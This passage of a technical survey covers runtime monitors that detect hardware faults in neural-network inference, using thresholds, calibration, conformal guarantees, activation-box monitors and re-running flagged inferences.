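As the check begins to miss faults, the upper threshold falls sharply, while the lower one hardly moves at first. If an inference is probably faulty, sending it to a check that misses one fault in ten risks a serious error, and a false alarm does less harm. This matters for reruns on the same device, which can reproduce a persistent fault and so appear to confirm a wrong answer. Pauker and Kassirer likewise make their thresholds depend on the reliability of the test.

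### How rare faults change the score thresholds

The thresholds so far are probabilities, but a monitor observes a score. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p / (1 − p) = π / (1 − π) × L

Here π is the base rate, the share of all inferences that are faulty. L is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more common a score is among faulty inferences than among fault-free ones.

With one fault in 10,000 inferences, the prior odds π/(1 − π) are 1/9,999. A likelihood ratio of about 10 then gives p = 0.001, and a ratio of about 90,000 gives p = 0.9. Scores between those two values belong in the confidence band.

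Few published scores could justify a fault verdict under these conditions. The supervising network that Cano-Páez and colleagues tested on ResNet-50 flagged 92.3% of critical faults and 3.8% of fault-free inferences, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 24. At this base rate, a flagged inference has only a 0.24% chance of being faulty, which is inside the band, so the best response is to check it. The next table applies the example's costs to 10,000 inferences, one of them faulty, and assumes the check catches every fault.

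| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Accept every output | 1,000 |
| Treat every flag as a fault | about 3,880 |
| Check every flagged inference | about 460 |
| Check every inference | 10,000 |

Acting directly on the flags would cost almost four times as much as having no monitor, but using them to choose which inferences to check would cut the cost by more than half.

The base rate also limits the size of the band. An inference belongs in the band only if p is at least R/M, and the average of p over all inferences is π, so the band can hold at most a share πM/R of them, which is one in ten in the example. Hellman and Raviv (1970) prove a similar limit for Chow's rule in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*. Under that rule, the share of rejected cases can't exceed the error rate without rejection divided by the highest error probability that the rule accepts.

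### Real base rates

One fault in 10,000 is a very high rate for healthy hardware on the ground. In *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues studied a small commercial chip that runs neural networks in products such as security cameras and medical devices. For each network, they injected more than two million faults into a simulation of the chip's circuits and combined the results with measured rates of bit flips. Their introduction puts the rate of silent data corruption below 0.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ per inference, or one in 10¹⁶, but their results section gives rates at or above that figure, which is why the chip falls short of the strictest safety level for cars. The argument below would hold even if the rate were twenty times higher.

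At 0.3 milliseconds per inference, one corruption in 10¹⁶ inferences is about one in 95,000 years of continuous use. At that rate, a monitor with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would raise about a hundred trillion false alarms for every real one. With M = 1000 and R = 1, even a low-confidence verdict would need a likelihood ratio of about 10¹³. No test set is large enough to show that a statistical score reaches that value, so the policy with the lowest expected loss is to accept every output unless there is a sign that sound hardware can't produce, such as a NaN in a network whose normal calculations never create one.

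Checking can still be worthwhile if a missed fault is costly enough. Suppose a check costs a millionth of a cent. Checking every inference on this chip would then be worthwhile only if a missed fault cost more than $100 million. If the monitor checked only flagged inferences, and a flag had a likelihood ratio of 24, the figure would be about $4 million. A fault that could cause a fatal crash might cost more than that, but a mislabeled photo would not.

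Tyagi and colleagues count only transient faults and assume that error-correcting codes protect the memory. The base rate can be much higher under other conditions. Google tested one of its TPUs, which are chips built for neural networks, in a proton beam. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports one silent corruption per 14.4 to 20 rad of radiation in that test. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts the dose for a shielded chip in low orbit at about 150 rad a year. These figures suggest 8 to 10 corruptions per chip per year, roughly a million times the rate of the Ethos chip. The comparison is crude because the chips differ greatly in size and the beam test did not count only changed labels. At 0.3 milliseconds per inference, even this rate is about one corruption in ten billion inferences.

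Defective chips can fail just as often on the ground. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports a median of 916,000 incorrect outputs per billion hours, or about one every 45 days, for machine-learning chips already known to be defective. Defective processors in the same study tended to fail repeatedly.

The largest increase comes from faults that corrupt many inferences in a row. In the proton-beam test by Memon and colleagues, the run of "bird" labels continued because the system did not refresh the corrupted part of its state between inferences. If nine such faults a year each lasted an hour before a reload, about one inference in a thousand would be wrong. After one corrupted inference, the next is very likely to be corrupted too. Methods that add up evidence over time use this dependence, which a monitor that treats each inference separately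 ignores.

### Why a softmax value cannot serve as p

Softmax values concern the label, not the hardware, so a value of 84% for "car" does not mean a 16% chance of a fault. They are poor probabilities even for the label. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network's wrong answers on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 80%.

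The order of the softmax values was still informative. On CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time. A score can therefore rank inferences well and still be useless as p until someone calibrates it, so that one in five of the inferences with p = 0.2 are faulty.

Common methods use held-out data to fit a curve that maps scores to probabilities. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant T before softmax. A T above 1 lowers the network's confidence without changing the predicted label.

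Calibration must also correct for the share of faults in the training data. Suppose half of a monitor's training examples were faulty, and its output of 0.99 is an accurate probability for that mixture, or odds of 99 to 1. If one inference in 10,000 is faulty in use, the same evidence gives odds of 99 to 9,999, so p is only about 1%. A fault verdict at p = 0.9 would require an output of about 0.99999. Mukherjee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *OraRefer*, make a correction of this kind in a system that screens mouth photographs for cancer. Because training oversampled cancer cases, they first adjust the network's probabilities to the true frequencies in the training data and then apply temperature scaling.

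If p is well calibrated, the engineer can also estimate how many faults the monitor misses by adding up p over the accepted inferences, without knowing which of them were faulty. Chow's 1970 paper similarly derives the error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds. But errors in p carry over to the estimate of missed faults and also affect the thresholds. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A monitor could likewise use different thresholds for "car" and "bicycle", whose normal logits may differ.

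### Quantiles, injected faults and budgets

Engineers rarely know p, M, F and R well enough to apply the formulas directly, so they often use a quantile of the scores on fault-free data instead, as in the uncertainty fingerprint. Detectors of unusual events generally learn from normal data alone because labelled examples of such events often don't exist, and the available ones seldom cover every kind (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020, *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*).

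A quantile fixes the false-positive rate but gives no information about missed faults. It is also weak support for a fault verdict when faults are rare. In the example with one fault in 10,000, a flag would need a likelihood ratio of 90,000, so the monitor could flag at most one fault-free inference in 90,000, even if it caught every fault. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 270,000 independent fault-free inferences without a false alarm. The CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images.

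The engineer injects faults to collect scores from faulty inferences. Comparing these with fault-free scores gives an estimate of the likelihood ratio for each range of scores, which the engineer converts into p using the expected base rate. The result depends on the fault model. In the GPU simulations by Tung and colleagues, errors recurred at regular distances that matched the groups of threads the chip runs together. Random single-bit flips lack this pattern, so thresholds tuned on them may be wrong for real defects.

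Thresholds estimated from small samples can also be unstable. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) reports lower and upper thresholds that varied substantially between five splits of the same data. An engineer can re-estimate the thresholds on several splits before relying on them.

When the losses from errors and rejections are hard to compare, the designer can set a limit instead. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the example of losses measured in different physical units. For a monitor, these might be injuries and milliseconds. Research on selective classification, in which a classifier answers only some of its cases, offers two other goals. As *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) explains, the designer can fix a minimum accuracy and decide as many cases as possible, or fix the share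 of cases to decide and make those decisions as accurate as possible.

Checking a fixed share of inferences suits a monitor that has spare capacity for, say, one check per hundred inferences. When faults are rare, it would check the 1% with the highest p, apart from any that already justify a fault verdict. The lowest p among the checked inferences then acts as the lower threshold. If it is 0.002, the threshold implies that a missed fault is 500 times as bad as a check. A limit on the share of faults missed is more useful here than a minimum accuracy, because a monitor that accepts every output is already 99.99% accurate when one inference in 10,000 is faulty.

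### What a held-out sample can guarantee

A sample of known faults that played no part in training can support a guarantee on missed faults. Mukherjee and colleagues use such a guarantee for patients with disease, and the same calculation applies to faults. Suppose an engineer has n faulty inferences and places the threshold at the lowest of their scores. The monitor will catch fewer than 90% of future faults only if all n scores happened to come from the highest 90% of possible fault scores. The chance of that is 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 29. In general, a true-positive rate of τ with a risk of failure δ requires

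n ≥ ln δ / ln τ

Guaranteeing a true-positive rate of 99% with 95% confidence requires 299 faults, and guaranteeing 99.9% requires 2,995. A weaker guarantee holds only on average over many possible samples. In the cancer study, the version with the weaker guarantee found 90.6% of patients with disease and correctly cleared 79.3% of the others. The version with 95% confidence found 95.0% but cleared only 61.0%.

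Conformal prediction extends the idea to three verdicts. For each new inference, it gives the labels "faulty" and "fault-free" each a nonconformity score, which is higher when the label fits the evidence less well, and removes any label whose score is above a cutoff. With n held-out examples and an accepted error rate α, the cutoff is the k-th smallest of their scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If one label remains, the monitor returns it as the verdict. If both or neither remain, it returns low-confidence.

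The guarantee is misleading if a single cutoff is calculated from both classes together. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026) tested this in *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, using passport photographs that a system can accept, reject or ask the person to retake. With a shared cutoff, the correct label remained plausible in about 90% of all cases. But for one of the 14 photo requirements, it remained plausible in only 37% of violations, because compliant pictures were far more common. Separate cutoffs for each class raised the figure for violations to between 89% and 92% on every requirement. Faults are much rarer than these violations, so a fault monitor would need separate cutoffs even more.

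For a yes-or-no question, conformal prediction is a way of choosing thresholds. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova compared it with thresholds tuned for a target share of retakes. One version counted a missed violation as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

| Rule | False alarms | Violations accepted | Decisions deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule | 2.7% | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| Two tuned thresholds, unequal costs | 1.5% | 4.8% | 7.3% |
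| Conformal, shared cutoff | 3.5% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Conformal, separate cutoffs | 3.9% | 3.9% | 10.4% |

The tuned thresholds caused fewer false alarms, but they came with no guarantee for violations. Separate conformal cutoffs provide a guarantee about the share of faults that the monitor misses. Because it covers only missed faults, it doesn't depend on the base rate, and an operator can't use it to work out how many alarms are real.

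The guarantee also doesn't limit the size of the band. In *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), the correct answer remained plausible in about 90% of cases, but 72.7% of cases stayed undecided. A fault monitor with a weak score could likewise meet its target while sending most inferences to a check.

All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as the held-out sample. A guarantee based on injected bit flips covers further injected bit flips, and it extends to real defects only as far as their scores resemble those of the injected faults. It can also stop holding when the inputs or the hardware change. Repeated errors from one damaged chip are not independent, so 29 wrong answers caused by a single defect provide less information than 29 independent faults.

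## Monitors that compare an inference with stored regions of correct and incorrect behaviour

A monitor can also reach three verdicts without estimating a probability. It stores the ranges of activations from training examples that the network classified correctly and from those that the network misclassified, and compares each new inference with both. Researchers built these monitors to detect unfamiliar or misclassified pictures, not hardware faults.

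### One box for each class

If a monitor watches a layer with two neurons, the two activations from each inference are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and 40 neurons give a point in 40 dimensions. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) run the training examples through the trained network and record each neuron's smallest and largest activation for each class, leaving out misclassified examples. These limits form a rectangle for two neurons and a higher-dimensional box for more. Quantile markers also rely on stored minima and maxima, but they summarise a whole layer.

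During use, the monitor looks up the box for the class the network has just predicted. It accepts the prediction if every activation lies within the box's limits and otherwise rejects it. A box stores only two numbers per neuron. Checking four layers for 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits took 2.1 seconds on a laptop. An older method, from *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), stores which neurons were on or off for each class. When Henzinger and colleagues tried it on a layer of 84 neurons, it ran out of memory at 8 GB.

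An activation outside the box is stronger evidence than one inside it, because no training example of that class produced the value that falls outside. Values that all fall inside may still form a new combination, since a box also contains empty space. A box in 40 dimensions has about a trillion corners, and the digit training set has only 60,000 pictures, so almost all the corners are empty. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (2022) describes a way to find corners far from any training data and exclude them by adding more boxes.

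Henzinger and colleagues reduce the empty space by dividing each class into clusters of similar points and drawing a box around each cluster. They find the clusters with k-means, which groups points around k centres, and add clusters one at a time until another would improve the fit by less than a chosen fraction, τ. A smaller τ therefore gives more and smaller boxes.

Small boxes catch more unfamiliar pictures but also raise more false alarms on normal ones. Enlarging the boxes slightly can reduce these false alarms. In a test with five digits that the network was trained on and five that it was not, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed every false alarm.

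### Separate boxes for the network's mistakes

The low-confidence verdict comes from *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* by Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, which gives each class two sets of boxes. For the class "truck", the correct boxes enclose the network's activations for trucks it labelled correctly, and the incorrect boxes enclose its activations for other objects it mislabelled as trucks. The monitor checks a new inference against both sets for the predicted class.

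| Inside a correct box? | Inside an incorrect box? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | accept |
| yes | yes | uncertain |
| no | yes | reject |
| no | no | reject |

The last two rows have the same verdict, but activations inside only an incorrect box resemble a known mistake, while activations outside every box resemble nothing in the training data. An engineer looking for the cause of a rejection would want the monitor to record which case occurred.

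Wu and colleagues illustrate the construction with a small network that has two neurons in its last layer. Four examples of class 1, all labelled correctly, give the activations (0.08, 0.06), (0.22, 0.16), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71), rounded to two decimal places. Two examples of class 2, wrongly labelled as class 1, give (0.29, 0.28) and (0.39, 0.38).

A single box around the four correct points runs from 0.08 to 0.79 for the first neuron and from 0.06 to 0.71 for the second. It contains the whole incorrect box, which runs from 0.29 to 0.39 and from 0.28 to 0.38. Clustering replaces the large box with two small ones, one around the two lower points and one around the two upper points. The table gives the verdicts for four new inferences that the network labels as class 1.

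| Activations | One large correct box | Two small correct boxes |
|---|---|---|
| (0.14, 0.13) | accept | accept |
| (0.34, 0.33) | uncertain | reject |
| (0.58, 0.56) | accept | reject |
| (0.95, 0.40) | reject | reject |

Before clustering, the point (0.34, 0.33) is uncertain because it lies in both a correct and an incorrect box. After clustering, it lies only in the incorrect box. The point (0.58, 0.56) lies in the gap between the two clusters, which contains no training examples, yet the large box accepts it. A monitor can therefore return few uncertain verdicts even if its boxes are much too large.

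### Measuring the size of the boxes

To measure how much empty space clustering removes, Wu and colleagues divide the large box into cells, which they call giving the box a resolution. With n examples, they cut each side into n equal parts, so the four correct examples above give a grid of 4 × 4 = 16 cells. Each small box touches one cell, so the clustering coverage is 2/16, or 12.5%.

In a layer with many neurons, the grid has too many cells to count one by one, so Wu and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds on the coverage. The upper bound is the sum of the coverage of all the small boxes, and the lower bound is that sum minus the overlap between each pair of boxes. In their digit test, the two bounds differed by less than one part in a thousand.

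Coverage helps the engineer choose τ. Changing τ hardly affects coverage when τ is close to 0 or 1, so the engineer can concentrate the search on the values in between.

### Box size and uncertain verdicts

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They built 480 monitors, one for each combination of ten classes, four layers and twelve values of τ. The test set contained 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing, which a digit monitor should reject.

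With large boxes, the monitors on the last layer accepted many of the clothing pictures. Smaller boxes generally rejected more of them, although τ made no difference for some classes, such as 3, 5, 6 and 9. The number of digits accepted hardly changed until τ was very small, usually below 0.1. For most classes, the number of uncertain verdicts started at zero or fell to zero as the boxes shrank. The study reports these numbers as curves, without an overall percentage.

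This network classified 99.76% of its 60,000 training pictures correctly, which left about 144 mistakes, or some 14 per class, for building the incorrect boxes. With so few examples, these boxes may cover only a small part of the region where mistakes occur. Wu and colleagues warn that a very small τ can produce boxes around single examples. Such boxes hardly ever overlap, so the uncertain verdicts disappear, but the monitor can no longer recognise new pictures that differ only slightly from those examples.

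The best layer to monitor also varied. It was the output layer for the network trained on digits, but usually the fourth from last for the one trained on clothing, and Wu and colleagues found no general rule for predicting which layer would be best.

### Coarse boxes and inseparable classes

Wu and colleagues give two possible causes for a high share of uncertain verdicts. The boxes may be too coarse, as in the example with one large correct box, in which case smaller boxes remove the overlap. Alternatively, the network may not separate the classes, so right and wrong answers produce similar activations.

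Suppose the two mislabelled examples had produced the points (0.71, 0.63) and (0.77, 0.69). Both lie between the correct points (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71), so the boxes would overlap until clustering shrank them almost to single points. Refinement can't fix this, so the engineer would have to monitor another layer, use a shape other than a box, or change the network.

To find out which cause applies, the engineer lowers τ step by step and runs the monitor on test data. If the uncertain verdicts disappear while the monitor still accepts normal pictures, the boxes were too coarse. If shrinking the boxes further catches more unfamiliar pictures only by also rejecting normal ones, boxes cannot separate the two groups in that layer.

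Wu and colleagues thus treat uncertain verdicts mainly as a sign that the monitor or the network needs improvement. They do not check these inferences further, and they count an unfamiliar picture with an uncertain verdict as missed when they calculate the true-positive rate. A system that checked such pictures could catch some of them, so its detection rate might be higher than they report.

### Asking an authority for the label

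*Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2021) adds a follow-up check to a monitor with two verdicts. After each warning, an outside authority, usually a person, supplies the correct label. The system then uses these labels to adjust the monitor and to train a copy of the network on new classes.

The monitor replaces the yes-or-no box test with a distance from the centre of a cluster:

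d = max_i |p_i − c_i| / r_i

For each neuron i, the monitor takes the absolute difference between the activation p_i and the cluster's centre c_i, and divides it by r_i, half the width of the box around the cluster. If a neuron has a centre of 0.5 and a half-width of 0.2, an activation of 0.8 gives 1.5. The distance to the cluster is the largest of these values over all neurons. If a class has several clusters, the monitor uses the distance to the nearest one. It gives a warning when this distance exceeds a threshold, which starts at 1, roughly the edge of the box.

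If the authority confirms the network's label, the warning was false. Once fewer than 90% of warnings are correct, the system recalculates the cluster centres and raises the threshold part of the way towards the distance that caused the false warning. If the authority gives a different label, the system stores the example. When it has enough examples of a new class, typically 5% of the average class size in the original training data, it retrains the copy and rebuilds the monitor.

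Lukina and colleagues started with networks trained on about half of the classes in each dataset. They capped the number of questions put to the authority and measured precision, the share of warnings that were correct.

| Dataset | Maximum questions | Adaptive distance | Boxes | Softmax below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 81% | 60% | 71% |
| Clothing | 3,000 | 74% | 54% | 70% |
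| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 75% | 61% | 53% |
| Traffic signs | 1,960 | 67% | 70% | 75% |
| Letters and digits | 11,280 | 81% | 71% | 69% |

The adaptive distance had the highest precision on every dataset except traffic signs. But about half of the pictures at the start came from unknown classes, so even random warnings would have been right about half the time. Precision would be much lower where such pictures are rare. The method also assumes an authority that is always right and answers immediately. Retraining can be slow too, and rebuilding the CIFAR-10 monitor took about 41 minutes on average.

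Asking the human authority for a label would not reveal whether the hardware was faulty. If the network labelled a truck as a bird, the authority would answer "truck" whether a bit had flipped or the network had made an ordinary mistake. Adaptation could also hide a persistent fault. If the fault shifted the activations without changing the label, the authority would confirm the label, and the system might raise the threshold until the monitor accepted the shifted values.

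### Graded box scores

A later method, from *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026), measures how badly an inference violates the boxes. It either counts the monitored values that fall outside the limits of the best-fitting box or adds up how far outside they fall. A score of zero means that one box contains all the monitored values.

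Yahiaoui and colleagues use a single threshold, but an engineer could set two and give a low-confidence verdict to inferences slightly outside a box, near the edge of the correct region. The method of Wu and colleagues instead gives that verdict where correct and incorrect regions overlap.

The count separated normal pictures from clearly different ones with an AUC of 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. For unfamiliar pictures that resembled the training data, the AUCs were 0.91 and 0.77. Using more clusters improved detection on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, where each class has fewer pictures, it slightly worsened detection of the unfamiliar pictures that resembled the training data, probably because minima and maxima from small clusters are unreliable.

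### What hardware faults would require

None of these box studies injects hardware faults. Cheng and colleagues, who cover several of the methods in their tutorial, leave such faults to established safety engineering under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles.

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) provide the closest evidence in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They stored one minimum and one maximum for each monitored layer, rather than for each neuron and class, and flipped one random bit per image in three image classifiers that used 32-bit numbers. Excluding cases with NaN or infinity, about 99% or more of the faults that made a correct classification wrong pushed an activation outside the limits, while no fault-free test image did.

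These faults were easy to detect. More than 99% of the flips in stored weights that changed a label hit the top exponent bit, which makes a small number enormous. The result is weak evidence that faults leaving ordinary-looking values would be detected, and Tung and colleagues found such faults to be common in simulated GPU defects. Setting limits for each neuron rather than each layer might catch more of them. In ResNet-50, some layers had an upper limit of about 45, so a neuron that normally stays below 2 could rise to 40 without triggering an alarm.

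A three-way monitor for hardware faults would also need different incorrect boxes. Wu and colleagues draw theirs around the mistakes of a healthy network, which a hardware-fault monitor should classify as no-fault. The engineer would have to inject faults and draw boxes around the activations of inferences whose label changed. But if different faults raise different neurons to values such as 10^37, a single box around all these activations could also contain most of the normal region, and the monitor would then return an uncertain verdict for most sound inferences. The engineer could leave out these extreme cases because they already lie outside the correct boxes.

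The tests would have to inject faults both before and after the watched layer. A fault before the layer might move a truck's activations into a correct box for "bird", and the monitor would then accept the wrong label. A fault after the layer leaves the watched activations unchanged, but if it changes the label to "bird", the monitor compares the truck's activations with the boxes for "bird" and may find them outside.

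NaN needs a separate check, because every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. A program that looks only for activations below the minimum or above the maximum would therefore accept NaN. The distance score of Yahiaoui and colleagues, coded exactly as printed, would give NaN a distance of zero, the same as a normal value.

The engineer would then count how often each verdict occurs with and without faults, using unfamiliar and ambiguous pictures as well as normal ones. The two rates for the uncertain verdict give its likelihood ratio. This ratio and the base rate together determine whether a check is worthwhile.

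## Running the inference again: what it settles and what it costs

The most direct check after a low-confidence verdict is to run the same input through the network again and compare the two outputs. This needs no extra training data and no knowledge of which component might have failed. It detects transient faults well, but a persistent fault can produce the same wrong answer twice.

### Comparing two runs

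Suppose the monitor returns a low-confidence verdict on a picture that the network has labelled "truck". The system holds the label back, runs the picture through the network again from the first layer, and compares the two labels. The table shows what can happen when a fault-free network would answer "car".

| Hardware | First run | Second run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound | car | car | agree |
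| transient fault in the first run | truck | car | differ |
| transient fault in the second run | car | truck | differ |
| persistent fault | truck | truck | agree |
| intermittent defect | truck | car or truck | either |

If the labels differ, at least one run was corrupted, but two labels aren't enough to tell which. A third run can settle this by majority vote. If the labels agree, the system can rule out a critical fault that affected only one run. It can't rule out a persistent fault, because it has no correct label ("car") to compare against. It also can't rule out an ordinary mistake by a sound network.

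Comparing labels is enough to find transient critical faults, since these change the label by definition. Comparing all the scores would also reveal harmless faults, but it would raise more alarms.

The share of critical faults the whole system catches is the share the monitor flags multiplied by the share of flagged faults the second run exposes. If the monitor flags 90% of critical faults and the second run misses one in ten of those because the fault persists, the system catches 81%.

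### Average work and the slowest case

Let one ordinary inference count as one unit of work. The monitor adds k units to every inference, a share u of inferences is doubtful, and each re-run adds r units. The average work per inference is then

1 + k + ur

With k = 0.01, u = 0.1 and r = 1, the average is 1.11 units. Running every inference twice would take 2, so the monitor saves almost half the work. Because faults are rare, nearly all the doubtful cases are false alarms, and u is close to the monitor's false-positive rate.

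The 1.11 units is an average. Nine in ten inferences take 1.01 units and one in ten takes 2.01. A real-time system has to deliver each result by a fixed time, so its designer must plan for 2.01 units.

Suppose a camera sends a picture every 25 milliseconds, an inference takes 20 milliseconds, and each result must reach the brakes within 30 milliseconds. The average time of 22.2 milliseconds is within that limit, but a doubtful picture takes 40.2 milliseconds and misses the deadline. The next picture has to wait, so its result takes 35.4 milliseconds, and the one after that takes 30.6, which means a single re-run makes three results late.

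Doubtful pictures may also come in groups, for example when a car drives into fog. If every picture in a sequence is doubtful, the average rises to 2.01 and the system falls further behind with each picture. Mahmoud and colleagues warn that this can happen with pictures unlike the training data, and suggest switching temporarily to a protection method with constant overhead.

A designer can run the check on spare hardware, use a check that needs less computation than a full inference, or act on a provisional answer while the check runs. Otherwise, inference must be fast enough to run twice within the deadline.

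### Re-running inferences with a narrow margin

Mahmoud and colleagues' method, inference-level resilience, re-runs an inference when Top2Diff, the gap between the two highest class probabilities, is below a threshold. They tested it on seven image classifiers that use 8-bit integers. For each picture that a network classified correctly, out of a set of 40,000, they injected 1,000 single bit flips into activations. For each threshold from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, they recorded the share of critical faults covered and the share of inferences repeated.

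With Top2Diff, covering 90% of critical faults took 17% extra work on average and 9% for ResNet-50. A rule based on the highest probability alone took 31% on average and 18% for ResNet-50. This advantage is consistent with Top2Diff's closer correlation with vulnerability (−0.93 on AlexNet). Results were similar on a separate set of 10,000 images.

The last few per cent are expensive. Some faults change the label of a picture with a wide margin, and a re-run rule can reach those pictures only with a threshold so high that it repeats almost everything. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore add a second method, which duplicates the most vulnerable feature maps within each inference. They estimate a feature map's vulnerability as

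vulnerability = share of the network's multiplications × probability that an error there changes the output

The network computes selected feature maps twice and compares the copies. Used alone, this duplication reached 90% coverage with 62% extra computation. The combined method also re-runs pictures with narrow margins, and the designers choose which feature maps to duplicate based on the faults that the re-runs miss. It covered 99.78% of critical faults with about 48% extra computation, or about 20% on ResNet-50. Either method alone would have needed nearly 100% extra computation for nearly full coverage.

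The measured running time rose much less, by an average of 1.6% on the GPU of a small embedded computer and 7.7% on its main processor. This is partly because the timing test included only the duplicated feature maps, not the re-runs. The GPU was also processing one picture at a time, which probably left many of its arithmetic units idle, so it could compute the additional feature maps with little added time. A re-run can't be done in parallel like this, because it starts only after the first result is known. The 1.6% therefore doesn't cover the whole method and can't be used to judge whether it would meet a deadline.

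The margin rule flags a vulnerable picture whether or not a fault has occurred, so when the first and second runs disagree, either is about equally likely to be the corrupted one. The system would need a third run to decide between them. Disagreements are so rare that the third run hardly changes the average work, but it raises the slowest case from about 2 units to about 3.

### Confident wrong answers

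A re-run can't help if the monitor doesn't trigger one. Suppose a fault-free network would give a picture 51% for car and 49% for truck, and a fault changes this to 4% and 95%. The fault raises the margin between the top two classes from 0.02 to 0.91. A monitor that re-runs inferences with a margin below 0.5 would accept the corrupted result, even though it would have re-run the fault-free inference.

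The correlation of −0.93 was calculated with the fault-free margin, which the monitor can't measure once a fault has altered the output. If the 90% coverage figure was also calculated from fault-free margins, a deployed monitor would catch fewer faults. The difference should be smaller in 8-bit networks, where a bit flip can't produce a very large value. For 32-bit networks, Mahmoud and colleagues consider range checks highly effective.

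Catching a confident wrong answer requires evidence other than the margin. The supervising network of Cano-Páez and colleagues uses the other logits. A duplicated feature map can expose a fault however confident the final answer is. A monitor can also compare the label with that of a separate network.

### A small classifier and a fixed budget of re-runs

*Concurrent Classifier Error Detection (CCED) in Large Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Reviriego, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a random forest classifier that takes all the softmax probabilities as input. The forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on whether the probabilities look like those of a corrupted inference.

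They tested it on two large models, CLIP and BERT. CLIP classifies a picture by choosing the closest match among short texts that describe the possible classes. They tested two versions of it, RN50 with 102 million parameters and ViT with 427 million. They used BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, to recognise emotions in sentences and to find answers to questions in a text. They flipped one random bit in a model's parameters at a time and kept the cases in which the answer changed. Each data set was half these cases and half fault-free inferences.

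They then set a limit on the share of fault-free inferences that the system could repeat, and chose the threshold that caught the most faults within that limit.

| Model and task | Accuracy without faults | Faults detected, 5% repeated | 10% repeated | 20% repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50, CIFAR-10 | 68.7% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 97.5% |
| CLIP RN50, CIFAR-100 | 39.0% | 70.3% | 78.4% | 85.0% |
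| CLIP RN50, mini-ImageNet | 68.1% | 59.7% | 67.8% | 76.3% |
| CLIP ViT, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| CLIP ViT, CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 98.1% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| CLIP ViT, mini-ImageNet | 84.4% | 94.2% | 95.3% | 96.1% |
| BERT, emotions | 92.1% | 96.9% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| BERT, questions | 70.4% | 98.7% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

Reviriego and colleagues suggest that detection works better when the main model is accurate, because its normal outputs then have one large probability and many small ones. This explains the difference between the two versions of CLIP but not all the results in the table, so an engineer can't predict the detection rate from accuracy alone. RN50 is about equally accurate on CIFAR-10 and mini-ImageNet, yet with a 10% budget the classifier caught 95.4% of faults on the first and 67.8% on the second. BERT answered only 70.4% of the questions correctly, but the classifier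 still caught 99.3% of its faults.

The random forest took about 0.01 milliseconds per inference, compared with 43 to 251 milliseconds for CLIP and 8 to 11 for BERT. In the formula, k is therefore below 0.001, and with a 10% rerun budget the average inference takes about 1.10 times the usual time. A flagged inference still takes slightly more than twice the usual time.

After an alarm, the system runs the inference again. If the classifier raises a second alarm, the system ignores it and accepts the second answer. The reasoning is that a transient fault would be gone by then, so the second alarm must come from an unusual input or an ordinary mistake by the model. Without this rule, a difficult picture could trigger re-runs forever.

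The rule depends on faults not persisting. Reviriego and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that large models often don't fit on the chip, so the system reloads the parameters for every inference. Reloading removes an error in the chip's copy, but if the error is in main memory, the system loads the same wrong value. The second run then gives the same wrong answer and raises the same alarm, and the system ignores the alarm.

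A designer could use the second alarm instead of discarding it. On hardware that repeats a calculation exactly, two fault-free runs of the same input produce the same scores and therefore the same alarm. If the second run raises no alarm, the scores have changed, so one of the runs was corrupted. If it raises the alarm again and the labels agree, the cause could be a difficult input or a persistent fault. A three-way monitor could leave the verdict at low-confidence and pass the case to a different kind of check.

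### A smaller network as a second opinion

*DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) runs a small checker network alongside the main one on every input. If the two networks give the same label, the system accepts it. If they disagree, the system runs the main network again and accepts the second answer, even if it still differs from the checker's. The disagreement can be read as a low-confidence verdict, although the system has no explicit third verdict. Because the test compares labels rather than margins, it can catch confident wrong answers.

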